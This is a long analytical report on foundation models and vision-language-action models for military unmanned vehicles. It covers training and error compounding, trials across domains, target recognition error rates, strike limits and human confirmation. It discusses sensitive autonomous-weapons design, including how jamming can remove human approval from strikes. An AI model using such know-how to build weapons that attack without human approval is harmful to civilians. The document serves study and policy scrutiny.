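The next stage is imitation learning. A person drives the vehicle while a computer records the images, the instruction and the driver's actions. Training then adjusts the parameters to make the recorded actions more probable, by maximising the average of log π(a | o, l) over the recordings.

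Each recording needs an instruction that matches what the vehicle did, and these take a lot of work to write. Liu and colleagues had GPT-5 write instructions and questions for their simulated flights, but the 200 people who checked them approved only 60 percent. A military developer who skipped this check might train a truck on thousands of instructions that describe the wrong route.

The recordings also contain the drivers' mistakes. Developers used to discard bad recordings, but Ai and colleagues keep them, label their quality from 1 to 5, and mark the segments where the robot made a mistake. When they use the model, they ask for quality 5 and no mistakes. They tested this on laundry folding by adding more and more lower-quality recordings, and found that the model kept improving with the labels but could get worse without them.

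Practising in simulation is cheaper, and crashes hurt nobody. Liu and colleagues generated about 72,000 flights in 13 virtual environments, including university campuses and disaster ruins reconstructed from real images. They used no recordings of real flights. After imitation learning they added reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times and software scores each attempt. Their scoring rewards progress towards the goal and penalises collisions and stopping in the wrong place. *UAV-Flow++* (2026) uses the same two stages in the same order, but its imitation stage also includes real flights.

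A simulation contains only what its developers put into it. If a virtual field looks realistic but has no soft ground, a model trained there to drive a truck will not learn to slow down before mud.

### How small errors grow

Another weakness of imitation learning comes from the drivers' skill. Good drivers keep the truck in the middle of the track, so nearly all the recordings show the track from there. If the truck drifts half a metre to the right, the model receives a view that is rare in its training data. The model is then more likely to make another mistake, and the truck can drift further until it runs off the track.

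This is a form of distribution shift that the model causes through its own actions, so it can fail even on the track where it was trained, in the same weather. Distribution shift usually comes from a change in the environment, such as when a model trained in summer has to drive in snow.

In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell, then at Carnegie Mellon University, calculated how often such a model can go wrong over a whole drive. Suppose the drive has T steps, and the model makes a mistake with probability ε at each step as long as it sees the kind of view the human driver saw. In the worst case, the model acts wrongly at every step after its first mistake, and the expected number of wrong steps can grow as εT². If the model could get back on course at once, each mistake would affect only one step, and the expected number would be about εT.

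With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, εT² is 10 and εT is 0.1. A model that never recovers from a mistake has an expected cost of about 5, because it has roughly a one in ten chance of making a mistake, and a mistake spoils about half of the drive on average. Ross and Bagnell's figure of 10 is an upper bound that also covers less favourable cases. At ten decisions a second, 100 steps is only ten seconds of driving. Over 1,000 steps, εT² is 1,000, so the bound no longer rules out a drive that goes wrong from beginning to end, while εT is only 1.

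Real driving is often more forgiving than the worst case, because the view from half a metre off centre is not completely new to the model and the recordings include small corrections by human drivers. But the formulas show why adding more recordings of perfect driving is a poor remedy. It may reduce ε, but it does not teach the model how to get back on the track.

For that, the model needs examples of recovery. In 2011, Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed a method called DAgger. The model drives, an expert marks the right action for each situation the model gets into, and the developers retrain the model with these new examples. If the expert can correct any mistake within, say, five steps, the cost falls to about five times εT, or 0.5 in the example. Liu and colleagues have their model practise recovery without an expert, by starting some of its simulated attempts with a disturbance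 at a turn.

Learning from human takeovers is a practical version of this. A safety driver, either in the vehicle or watching remotely, takes control when the model goes wrong. The recording shows how to recover, for example by steering from the edge of a ditch back to the track. Careful demonstrations rarely contain such recoveries. Ai and colleagues include these interventions in π0.7's training data.

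Takeovers provide incomplete training data. The driver corrects only the mistakes he notices, and a cautious driver intervenes so early that the data never include serious trouble. The seconds before a takeover also record the model's mistake, so developers have to remove or label them to keep the model from learning to repeat it. If a truck drives the same loop for weeks, the number of takeovers may fall because the model has learned that loop, which is little evidence of how it would drive on other ground.

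Scout AI's recordings from field tests would be useful for this kind of training. The company's funding announcement calls Fury "the most capable AI foundation model for war" (Scout AI, 2026) but gives no figures for hours of driving, takeovers or the distance between takeovers, so readers cannot compare Fury with other driving systems. According to Jacobs, the company estimated that the system needed at least another year of development before it would be ready to deploy.

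### Results on unfamiliar tasks

The best published results come from household robots. *π0.5* (2025) describes an earlier Physical Intelligence model that the company tested only in places that were not in its training data, including three real homes. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7's success rates were often above 90 percent on tasks it had trained on and 60 to 80 percent on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. In one test, it folded shirts with a pair of large industrial arms, although none of its laundry recordings came from those arms. It succeeded 80 percent of the time, compared with 80.6 percent for ten experienced human operators who were also folding shirts with these arms for the first time.

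A company ran these tests on its own product. Ai and colleagues also acknowledge that, with so much training data, it is hard to say which tasks are new to the model.

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models from several developers, including π0.5 but not π0.7, in offices, parks, homes and factories. It compared pairs of models 5,699 times at 124 sites in September and October 2026, without adapting the models to the tasks. General-purpose AI agents did about as well as the specialised VLAs, but none of the systems could complete the tasks reliably.

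Success rates are lower for drones. Liu and colleagues tested a model that had never trained on a real flight, with all the computing done on board the drone. They made 100 real flights at four locations, two of which the model had seen in simulated reconstructions. An operator typed in an instruction to fly to one landmark, or to two in order, and nobody intervened after that. The drone succeeded 48 times. With only 100 flights, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 38 to 58 percent.

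In simulation, the same model succeeded in 63 percent of flights in places it had trained on and 53 percent in new ones. An earlier version reached the area around the goal in 68 percent of simulated flights but stopped there in only 57 percent, so in about one flight in nine the drone got to its destination and did not stop. Failing to recognise that it has arrived wastes a camera drone's battery, but could be much more serious for an armed vehicle.

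### Whether a small military dataset is enough

Armed forces have far fewer recordings of their vehicles than there are images on the internet. Companies that adapt base models for military use are therefore betting that broad pretraining will make up for a small military dataset.

*What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for this. The researchers gave π0.5 ten simulated household tasks, and it failed at all of them. It succeeded 33.5 percent of the time after a single demonstration of each task, and 91.2 percent after practising by itself with reinforcement learning. The practice did not work when the researchers replaced the pretrained image-processing part with one that had no pretraining. On a real two-armed robot, average success on two tasks rose from 33.5 to 73.5 percent after about six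 hours of practice, though the researchers tested each task only 15 times.

Vehicles may also be easier to adapt than robot arms because they have fewer ways to move. A truck mostly turns, accelerates and brakes, while a robot hand needs a different grip for a mug and a book. Liu and colleagues found that a drone's short movements follow a few recurring patterns, and four basic shapes were enough for their method.

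But Kowshik and colleagues also changed the tasks after training, and some of the gains disappeared:

| Simulated test | Success after one demonstration | Success after further practice |
|---|---|---|
| Five tasks, unchanged | 38.9% | 88.7% |
| The same five, with two objects swapped | 0% | 0% |
| Four tasks, unchanged | 25.8% | 92.5% |
| The same four, with a target of a different shape | 6.3% | 29.0% |

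New colours, new textures and rephrased instructions reduced performance much less. Pretraining seems to protect a model when familiar things look different, but not when they require different movements. A truck trained this way might cope with a barn painted a different colour but fail when a bridge has collapsed and it has to cross the stream.

Larger sets of demonstrations do not always solve the problem either. Nguyen and colleagues gave each VLA 100 demonstrations per task, recorded with the same robot and in the same place as the later tests. On a humanoid robot, none of the models completed any of the five tasks, although they made partial progress. A model's performance before adaptation was also a poor guide to its performance afterwards, so a defence company cannot simply choose the base model with the best general results.

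Pretraining on one kind of machine may not help much with another. *WorldFly* (2026) compares a drone model with a drone adaptation of π0, an older Physical Intelligence model for robot arms. At street intersections missing from the training data, the drone model succeeded 31 percent of the time, three times as often as the adapted π0. The two models also differ in design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining.

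A small dataset can also teach a model to ignore its instructions. Ai and colleagues explain that if the robot in the training recordings always does the same thing in a given scene, the model will often copy that behaviour whatever the instruction. They checked for this by asking π0.7 to put the dishes in the bin and the rubbish in the dish tub, the reverse of what it had seen in training. It did much better than their earlier models. A truck trained only on drives from the gate to the fuel depot may go to the depot when an officer sends it somewhere else.

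Military developers also have fewer chances to let a model learn from its mistakes, because a truck that rolls over may not drive again, whereas a robot arm can drop a mug a hundred times. Some conditions are hard to record before a war, such as a road full of wreckage or an enemy trying to mislead the cameras.

These results support a weaker claim, that with good pretraining a small dataset can be enough to get a vehicle to do roughly the right thing. There is no public evidence that it is enough for reliable driving in places unlike the training ground. The dataset's contents may matter more than its size. When Ai and colleagues removed the most varied fifth of their robot data, π0.7 did substantially worse on new tasks than when they removed a fifth at random. An army with limited time would probably gain more from collecting an hour of driving data in each of fifty places than from collecting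 fifty hours on one track.

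## What has been shown in the air, on land, at sea and in space

Unmanned vehicles face different difficulties in each domain. A truck has to get round ditches and fallen trees. A jet meets almost no obstacles but covers 250 metres every second, an underwater vehicle can barely communicate, and a satellite has little power for computing. Most of the software that armed forces are known to have tried under these conditions is narrow autonomy. They have also tried a few foundation models, usually without publishing how well the models performed.

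### On land

Harper's *U.S. military gearing up for unmanned ground vehicle demo* (2026) reports that ground robots have been harder for the Pentagon to bring into service than drones or boats, partly because the terrain is rough and the obstacles are varied. Tall grass over a ditch, for example, looks much like tall grass over flat ground to a camera. After the Army assessed off-road software in 2024, the general in charge of its ground combat vehicles said that industry was "nowhere near where people think". Military Times' *Army picks 3 startups to fast-track self-driving squad vehicle* (2025) adds that those tests took place on trails and unimproved roads, so they were not truly off-road. The Army has since cancelled its plans to buy robotic combat vehicles and is looking for software that works on many kinds of vehicle.

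The best-documented attempt at such software is RACER, a programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began in 2021. DARPA's *RACER’s finish line* (2026) describes a set of algorithms, datasets and neural networks that can drive any ground vehicle with the right sensors, without GPS or a route mapped beforehand. The software predicts terrain that the sensors cannot see yet, such as the ground behind the crest of a hill, so the vehicle does not have to crawl over every crest in case there is a cliff beyond it. It drives more cautiously when its predictions are uncertain.

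DARPA says adapting the software to a new environment now takes a day instead of weeks. This would really help with distribution shift, but it also means the software still needs retraining for unfamiliar terrain. Someone has to collect data there first, which may be difficult if the enemy holds the ground.

Soldiers have used RACER vehicles in realistic exercises. In October 2025, at Fort Hood in Texas, Army engineers paired one with a rocket-fired explosive line that clears a path through a minefield. A month later, soldiers playing the enemy in a large exercise in California sent RACER vehicles on long-range reconnaissance, a job that can take human scouts 12 or 15 kilometres into hostile territory. DARPA's account omits the vehicles' speeds and how often a human had to take over, so it shows that they can do these jobs but not how reliably. The claim about GPS may also need qualification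 because, according to the U.S. Army's *Innovating warfighting*, soldiers direct the vehicles mainly by assigning them GPS locations. A vehicle could still find its own way to an assigned location.

In October 2026, four RACER vehicles searched for targets as a team at Fort Knox, Kentucky. An operator received a simulated warning with satellite images and sent the vehicles to the area. OKDiario's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*, which relays the Army's account, says the lead vehicle spotted a possible target halfway up a hill and stopped to await orders. Two others moved up to cover it, and after a human approved the shot, a simulated rocket hit a target about 275 metres away. Earlier tests had covered only parts of the system, at companies' own sites.

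Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* states that the RACER vehicles drive off-road at least as fast as a human could. OKDiario, citing the programme's official page, gives that speed only as RACER's minimum goal. DARPA planned another test with soldiers for December.

RACER's networks are trained to drive, and the operator sets a route by marking a grid on a map, neither of which requires a foundation model. The Army Research Laboratory has combined generative AI with robots that assess battle damage, and the U.S. Army's *Army advances research in robotics, AI and autonomy* says that the Army's robots can understand and respond to natural language, but this work is still research.

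Soldiers have tried at least one driving system that its maker describes as a foundation model. *The First Team tests autonomous vehicles* (Winston, 2026) shows troops of the 1st Cavalry Division experimenting with Scout AI's model during a field exercise at Fort Hood in April 2026. In the Defense Department's *1st Cavalry Division tests self-driving vehicles* (2026), a company commander and a supply specialist describe a self-driving system on a light Polaris vehicle. Neither source gives a distance, a speed or a number of takeovers, so the trial shows little more than that soldiers have handled such a system in the field.

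Some of the problems on land are mechanical, and a better AI model could only work around them, for example by choosing gentler slopes. From 4 to 13 November 2026, soldiers in Hawaii tested unmanned ground vehicles from six companies for carrying supplies and evacuating the wounded. Such vehicles are needed because moving one casualty can take four other soldiers, in tropical heat. MeriTalk reports that some of the vehicles lacked the mobility for the terrain, and that others were unstable because they carried their weight too high.

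Power was also a problem because batteries are hard to ship across the Pacific and lose performance in Arctic cold. Some soldiers therefore preferred combustion engines, which are noisy. An on-board computer running a large model would draw on the same batteries. The companies got about 45 days to improve their vehicles before a further assessment, and the Army may award each company up to $2 million for prototypes.

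Other programmes are also at the prototype stage. The Army wants a unit to have self-driving heavy trucks by the middle of fiscal 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Army Picks Carnegie Robotics To Be Autonomy Provider For Heavy Logistics Trucks*. Military Times reports that in July 2026 the Army chose four companies to build robots that breach minefields, and that it plans to assess a unit equipped with them in early 2027.

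### In the air

There are few obstacles high in the air, and software can describe the situation with a short list of numbers, such as the position, speed and heading of each aircraft. The main difficulty is speed. If a model takes 210 milliseconds to decide, as one large drone model did, a jet flying at 250 metres a second travels more than 50 metres in that time, and unlike a truck it cannot stop while the model computes. A slow model might still be able to choose tactics at long range, even if it could not fly a dogfight, because two such jets flying at each other from 50 kilometres apart have 100 seconds before they meet.

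The best-known AI fighter pilots were narrow systems, built for a single task. In 2020, software from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot five times out of five in a simulator. The software was trained by reinforcement learning, and the simulator gave it its opponent's exact position, which real sensors could not do. DARPA later put similar agents on the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board. In September 2023, the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human.

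DARPA did not say who won, but it said that the safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights. Getting that far took 21 test flights and changes to more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The agents could only manoeuvre against another aircraft at close range. An operator could not have switched them to another task, such as escorting a tanker, with an instruction in ordinary language.

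Shield AI, which bought Heron Systems in 2021, sells software called Hivemind that takes the place of a pilot. Shield AI (2026) says that Hivemind can fly around no-fly zones, respond to unexpected conditions and complete a mission without human intervention. Hivemind therefore does more than a homing kit, but software built for a limited set of missions could do all of these things, and the company does not describe it as a language model or a vision-language-action model (VLA). In a 2024 test, Hivemind flew two jet-powered target drones in coordinated manoeuvres with all the computing on board. Shield AI said it could have used 32 drones but used two because of the budget and the test's objectives. A test with two drones does not show that Hivemind can coordinate 32, because more aircraft can interfere with each other in more ways.

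Hivemind has a stronger record of moving between aircraft. It had flown on 11 types by September 2025, and Defense Daily's *Shield AI Flies Hivemind Autonomy Pilot Software On Airbus, Kratos Target Drones* reports that adding it to an Airbus target drone took less than three months. In March 2026 it flew a Northrop Grumman test aircraft through patrol and attack manoeuvres, then handed control back to Northrop's own software. Taylor (2026), in *Mission autonomy software flown on autonomous testbed by Northrop Grumman, Shield AI*, reports that, according to Northrop, one day of testing came between the ground trials and the flight. The aircraft was designed to accept other companies' software, so this was an easier case than most.

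The US Air Force wants its crewed fighters to fly with unmanned wingmen, which it calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft. One of them is the YFQ-44A from the defence company Anduril. It is also called Fury but is unrelated to Scout AI's model of the same name. Shephard Media's *Anduril marks new milestones with YFQ-44A flight tests* describes a flight in which the aircraft switched between Hivemind and Anduril's own software, Lattice, before landing.

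In autumn 2026, Shield AI, which sells Hivemind, announced that the software had carried out directives from an F-22 pilot in flight, and that in a separate test it had flown several wingmen in formation and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range (Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*). The company did not say how many aircraft flew in formation or which models they were, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*. The F-22 test is not evidence that the wingman understands language, because a pilot can also send a directive by picking it from a menu.

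The Air Force plans to have 500 combat-ready wingmen by 2032 and has requested $2.37 billion for the programme in fiscal 2027. If it gets them on schedule, software like Hivemind will fly many large armed aircraft, whether or not foundation models are ready. Shield AI is also putting Hivemind on an Australian loitering munition, which was still going through simulated strikes in October 2026, according to Defense Daily.

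Small attack drones use much simpler software, in narrow kits that fly the last stretch to a target a human has chosen. Any foundation model for small drones has to be more useful than these kits, whose software fits on a cheap board. The results so far are modest. Liu and colleagues' model completed just under half of its real flights. In Scout AI's demonstration, the ground vehicle drove to its waypoint and launched the drones, but Jacobs describes the target as an unarmed truck placed for the test. As far as is publicly known, neither test involved jamming or anyone shooting back.

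### At sea

Navigating the surface of the open sea is relatively easy for an unmanned boat because there are few obstacles and it usually has more time to react than a truck on a track. Waves can still hide a small boat or throw spray over a camera, and near a port the software has to obey the same collision rules as a human captain. Ukraine has sunk Russian warships with explosive boats, which is good evidence that unmanned boats can be effective. But operators steered them mainly by remote control over satellite links, so the attacks provide almost no evidence about foundation models.

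Under water, communication is the main constraint. Radio waves fade within a short distance in seawater, so vehicles usually communicate by sound, which travels at about 1,500 metres a second. A question and its answer take a total of 20 seconds to travel to and from a vehicle 15 kilometres away. The links also carry little data. At 1,000 bits a second, a plausible rate over a long distance, a 50-kilobyte photograph takes almost seven minutes to send. By the time it arrives, a vehicle moving at two metres a second is 800 metres from where it took the picture.

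A written order of 100 characters is only about 800 bits and takes less than a second to send over an acoustic link. Plain language therefore suits such a link much better than remote steering does, though a coded command would be even shorter. Interpreting the order is harder, because a large model on shore does not have access to what the vehicle's sensors detect. Either the vehicle must carry a model that can interpret the order, or someone must turn the order into a plan before the vehicle dives.

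The published research mostly takes the second approach. Strachan describes OceanChat, a system from Georgia Tech and the University of Notre Dame that, like Word2Wave, turns spoken or written instructions into structured mission plans. An operator can check such a plan on a screen before conventional software carries it out. This avoids many of the dangers of a model that improvises, but it also rules out replanning by the model, which would be most useful when the vehicle is out of contact.

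Researchers have also studied a supervisory agent that assigns roles to several underwater vehicles for one operator, and hand signals that divers use to tell a vehicle to hold its position or survey an area. Hand signals need only a small, fixed vocabulary, so a narrow classifier is enough. Strachan's article opens with a fictional scene in which a watch officer orders underwater vehicles by voice to destroy an intruder near a seabed cable. A real system would have to recognise the intruder in dark or murky water and receive the authorisation to strike over an acoustic link.

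### In space

Spacecraft rarely have to dodge anything and their paths are predictable, so a model often has minutes to make a decision, while one driving a truck has half a second. But a badly aimed burn uses fuel that nobody can replace. A satellite in low orbit may pass over a given ground station for only about ten minutes at a time. Radiation causes errors in computer chips, and a small satellite may have too little power for an on-board computer like Liu and colleagues'.

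*Language Models are Spacecraft Operators* (2024), by Victor Rodriguez-Fernandez, Alejandro Carrasco and colleagues, tested whether a language model could fly a spacecraft. The researchers entered a competition in which software manoeuvres one spacecraft relative to another that does not cooperate, for example by chasing it. The model received a text description of the situation and replied with thrust commands. With worked examples in its instructions and some additional training, it came second.

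The result is striking for a model designed to produce text, but the competition ran in Kerbal Space Program, a video game with simplified physics. The game supplied exact positions and speeds, which a real spacecraft must estimate from its sensors, and the model did not have to fit on a satellite's computer.

Two later trials used real vehicles. NASA reported that its Perseverance rover made two drives on Mars in December 2025, each of more than 200 metres, along routes that Anthropic's Claude had planned from images. Claude ran on Earth, and engineers checked the plans in simulation before sending them to the rover. In October 2025, researchers at the University of Würzburg in Germany let a neural network turn their small satellite InnoCube to a new orientation in orbit. That network ran on board, but it had been trained by reinforcement learning for only this task. Neither trial was military,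 and neither put a foundation model in direct control of a spacecraft.

### Ukrainian, Russian and Chinese systems

The AI documented on Ukrainian drones is mostly narrow, but Russia's V2U drone is harder to classify. Ukrainian specialists found a computer in the V2U, but an ordinary vehicle-recognition network would also need one like it. The computer therefore does not show that the drone uses a large model to operate autonomously.

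Reuters reported in October 2025 that the Chinese state-owned arms maker Norinco had unveiled the P60, a military vehicle that it says is "powered by DeepSeek" and can carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. DeepSeek is a Chinese company known for its open-weight language models. Reuters also found signs of military interest in DeepSeek, including for drone swarms, in patents and procurement records.

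It is unclear what DeepSeek's model does in the P60. The model might interpret a commander's orders while separate software drives, or it might help with the driving. A manufacturer's unveiling is weak evidence of performance, and a patent can describe a machine that nobody has built. The evidence shows that Chinese developers are trying to use large models in unmanned vehicles, but it does not establish how far they have got.

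### One model for every domain

In February 2026, Scout AI said that its single layer of software could "scale across all domains". The accompanying demonstration involved one ground vehicle and several drones. In April, the company said that Fury enables orchestration "across air, land, sea, and space". Neither announcement describes a trial at sea or in space.

The claim is easier to believe for an orchestrator than for a model that drives. An orchestrator mostly handles maps, times and lists of commands, and it can learn what a boat can do from a manual. Defense Daily reports that in October 2026, General Dynamics Land Systems agreed to work with Primordial Labs on a limited version of the same idea, adding Primordial's language software, Anura, to General Dynamics combat vehicles. Crews would state a goal, and Anura, running entirely on board, would operate the vehicle's existing sensors,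 radios and drones. The companies have not announced a finished product.

A model that drives has to know how its vehicle moves, and the vehicles have little in common:

| Vehicle | What the model has to set | What happens while it computes |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | Steering, throttle and brakes | The truck can stop |
| Quadcopter | Speed and direction in three dimensions | It can hover until the battery runs low |
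| Jet | Heading, height and speed | It keeps flying, 250 metres every second |
| Underwater vehicle | Course and depth | It drifts, and its estimate of its position gets worse |
| Satellite | Orientation and thrust | It stays in its orbit |

A model that learns to stop when in doubt while driving trucks cannot use that behaviour to fly a jet. Behaviour learned on one land vehicle may not even suit another. BAE Systems and Forterra are adding self-driving software to the AMPV, a tracked armoured personnel carrier. A car slows down for a turn, but a heavy tracked vehicle needs more power because one of its tracks runs backwards to pivot it. The software "didn't realize that", a BAE vice-president says in Defense Daily's *BAE Systems Rolls Out New Autonomous AMPV* (2026). Engineers can correct such a problem once they know about it, but a model for all four domains would have many more for them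 to find.

Some evidence also supports sharing one model across different machines. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 folded shirts with unfamiliar robot arms, and Hivemind has flown aircraft of very different sizes. But each stayed within one domain, and Hivemind may use different trained models on different aircraft under the same name. Stronger evidence would come from a company running exactly the same parameters on a truck, a quadcopter and a boat, and publishing the number of human takeovers for each.

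Even use in a single domain seems to be some way off. TechCrunch reported in April 2026 that no company had yet deployed a VLA operationally. The American programmes described here were still at the trial and prototype stage in November 2026, and none of them suggests that a VLA has been deployed since that report, although a secret deployment would not show up in public announcements. Scout AI estimated in February 2026 that it would take at least another year, which would make February 2027 the earliest date.

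## Identifying targets and approving strikes

Scout AI is working on a group of munition drones that would fly with a larger "quarterback" vehicle with the computing power to command them. In one planned mission, the group would search an area for hidden enemy tanks and attack them, possibly without human intervention, according to TechCrunch's *Coby Adcock’s Scout AI raises $100 million to train its models*. Recognising the tanks would probably be harder than flying to them, and the drones' owners would have to decide how far to trust that recognition.

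### Recognising what someone names in words

A trained classifier, like the one in ZIR System's homing kit, scores each object against a fixed list of categories. If the list contains only tanks, trucks and cars, a combine harvester gets whichever label fits best, or none. To add harvesters, engineers have to collect pictures of them and retrain the classifier.

An open-vocabulary detector can search for whatever an operator describes, rather than only the object types on a fixed list. It learns from huge numbers of captioned pictures to turn image patches and phrases into sets of numbers, which are similar when the patch matches the phrase. An operator can then type "tank under a camouflage net", and the software flags every patch whose numbers are close enough to those of the phrase. Someone has to set how close they must be, and a looser setting finds more tanks but also wrongly flags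 more harvesters.

A VLM can also reason about the scene, and might infer from grass growing through a tank's tracks that the tank is a wreck. *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested such models on recognition tasks without first training them for those tasks. On one set of images, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 58 to 65 percent when it was told to reason step by step. CLIP, an older model that only matches images with phrases, scored between 5 and 11 percent. Newer models would probably do better than either.

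Nobody has measured how well a general model recognises most of the things an officer could name. Good results for "tank" and "truck" are weak evidence that it will recognise a "mobile radar", but it will answer as fluently about all three. According to *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), even leading VLMs often report objects that are not in the image. They also misjudge objects that are there, for example by describing a wreck as a working tank.

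In *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?*, Tsourveloudis (2026) tested five open-vocabulary detectors on 3,592 aerial images containing 86,558 objects in 80 categories. The best detector found a quarter of the objects and raised 2.2 false alarms for every correct detection. Another found 218 objects when given all 80 category names at once. It found up to 3,409 when given only the names of the categories present in each image, which is information nobody can give a drone in the field. Much of the problem was therefore confusion between categories.

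These detectors had learned mainly from photographs taken at ground level, where a car's wheels and doors are visible. A defence company would first train its model on aerial pictures, and Scout AI says it pretrains its models on military data. This should help a great deal, but Scout AI has not published error rates. The detectors' results also varied widely between collections of aerial images, so good results in one landscape do not guarantee good results in another.

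### How many alarms are right

Suppose that drones observe 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are enemy tanks. Their detector finds 95 percent of the tanks and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other vehicles. On average, it raises 9.5 true alarms (95 percent of 10) and 19.8 false ones (2 percent of 990). If the drones attacked on every alarm, only about a third of the vehicles they attacked would be tanks, even though the detector classifies 98 percent of all the vehicles correctly.

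The result depends heavily on how common tanks are:

| Tanks among 1,000 vehicles | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 20 | 5% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| 100 | 95 | 18 | 84% |
| 500 | 475 | 10 | 98% |

The detector is the same in every row of the table. It would look excellent on a test range with equal numbers of tanks and trucks, but nearly all of its alarms could be false over a road full of refugees. A search for a few hidden tanks in a large area, like the one Scout AI has in mind, is closer to the top of the table than the bottom.

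A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the main example, a second detector with the same error rates and independent errors would confirm, on average, 9 true alarms and 0.4 false ones, so 96 percent of the confirmed alarms would be right. But if one model misidentifies a harvester as a tank, another model trained on similar pictures will probably do the same. Viewing the object from a different angle or with a thermal camera is likely to help more than running a similar model on the same picture.

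Frequent false alarms can also lead people to switch a system off, according to research cited in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023). In one study of software that stops aircraft from hitting the ground, a pilot said that a single mistake would probably make pilots turn it off.

### Civilians, surrender and injury

Vehicle type is comparatively easy to recognise because it is visible and does not change. But the shape of a tank does not always show whose it is, because opposing sides can use the same model, as Russia and Ukraine do with the T-72.

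Whether a person is a legitimate target depends on their actions and role, and a camera may show neither. A pickup truck carrying ammunition under a tarpaulin looks the same from above as one carrying a farmer's pipes. A man with a rifle could be a soldier, a policeman or a shepherd. Soldiers normally settle such questions with information that isn't in the image, such as where the truck came from or what the neighbours say.

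The law of war protects civilians and soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. But a soldier may surrender by raising their hands for only a few seconds, and someone waving at a drone could be giving up or signalling to a friend. A soldier who lies still may be wounded, asleep or hiding. Developers have few pictures of such moments to train on. They can film actors surrendering in a field, but the footage may not look much like a real surrender in smoke and bad light.

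Tsourveloudis's test included a harmless version of this problem. It treated working and disused chimneys as separate categories, although they differ visibly only in smoke, so a detector had to recognise a temporary state as well as an object. A chimney tends to stay in one state for a while, but a soldier can drop his weapon after the drone has taken its last picture.

A general model has an advantage in recognizing surrender. ZIR System's kit has a single category for infantry, so it would presumably give a soldier the same label before and after he surrendered, whereas a VLM could detect that his hands are up. This only helps if the system then holds fire, and if someone has tested how often the VLM detects the gesture.

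### Limits on a strike

Recognition will sometimes fail, so developers also limit what a weapon can do once it has identified a target. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes an American approach called "compliance by design", in which developers build legal and operational limits into the machine from the start and a person makes the final decision to use force. Scout AI seems to let the customer decide more of these limits. Jay Adams, a retired Army captain who leads its operations team, told TechCrunch that its munition drones can be programmed to attack only in a specific area, or only with human confirmation. An army that chose only the area limit would let the model choose the targets.

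**Geographic boundary.** Ordinary code can enforce this limit regardless of the model's output. The boundary can also make identification more reliable. If scouts know that the 10 tanks are in a wood with only 30 other vehicles, the detector from the example would raise on average 9.5 true alarms and 0.6 false ones, so 94 percent of its alarms would be correct. But the drone has to determine its own position, which is harder if the enemy jams satellite navigation. Civilians can also enter the area at any time, and a car moving at 50 kilometres an hour crosses a one-kilometre square in 72 seconds.

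TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* describes a Swedish test in January 2026 in which a BAE Systems drone with software from Scaleout found several objects on a snowy test range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. People had set the mission's parameters, including a map, and a pilot stood by but did not have to intervene. The test shows that a small drone can choose and strike a target within limits set by people, but one strike on a test range is little evidence of how such a drone would perform where civilians live.

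**Time limit.** The longer an approval lasts, the more can change in the area after the commander last checked it. A bus is less likely to drive up during a two-minute approval than during a two-hour one. Ordinary code can enforce this limit too, but the designers have to decide what an armed drone does when time runs out. For example, it could fly home or destroy itself.

A target list might allow a drone to attack only tanks and artillery. Unlike a geographic boundary or a time limit, the list works only if the model recognises targets correctly. If the drone mistakes a harvester for a tank, its software will not register a violation.

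The danger is greater without a target list. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) cites a New Scientist report in which a Ukrainian drone maker confirms that ten quadcopters once flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. They reportedly killed two Russian soldiers. Those instructions would also have made a medic or villager there a target. The account depends on the manufacturer's word and describes a single test. CSIS finds that Ukrainian systems typically do not find, select and attack targets on their own.

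**Human confirmation and abort.** Requiring confirmation keeps a human "in the loop", because the system cannot attack until the operator approves. If the operator can only abort, the human is "on the loop", and the attack goes ahead even when the operator is busy or has lost contact. An abort order also has to arrive in time, and a drone flying at 20 metres a second covers the last 100 metres in five seconds.

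Both need a working link, so designers have to choose what the drone does when the link is lost. If the drone holds fire, the enemy can protect his tanks by jamming the link. If it attacks anyway, jamming removes the human from the decision.

Scout AI's public statements do not make clear which choice it has made. Its co-founder Collin Otis says the software is designed to operate under defined rules of engagement, and the company says its safeguards are in line with the Geneva Conventions. But Jacobs reports that in the company's demonstration, one drone received "computational clearance" to detonate its charge and no human intervened in real time.

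### Whether people correct the machine

Human confirmation prevents mistakes only if people reject bad recommendations. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine, and algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting a machine's good advice.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found a strong automation bias. In the first experiment, 135 people took part in a simulated drone war and were reminded that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. A second experiment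 repeated this online with 423 people.

When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58 percent of the time in the first experiment and 67 percent in the second, even though it had told them at the start that it could be wrong. Their accuracy in those rounds fell from 72 to 54 percent in the first experiment. In the second, it fell from 65 to 41 percent, which is worse than random guessing.

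Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task did not model military procedure. The participants had no military training and were relying on their memory of something they had barely seen. Those who kept their answer had been more confident in it beforehand than those who changed it.

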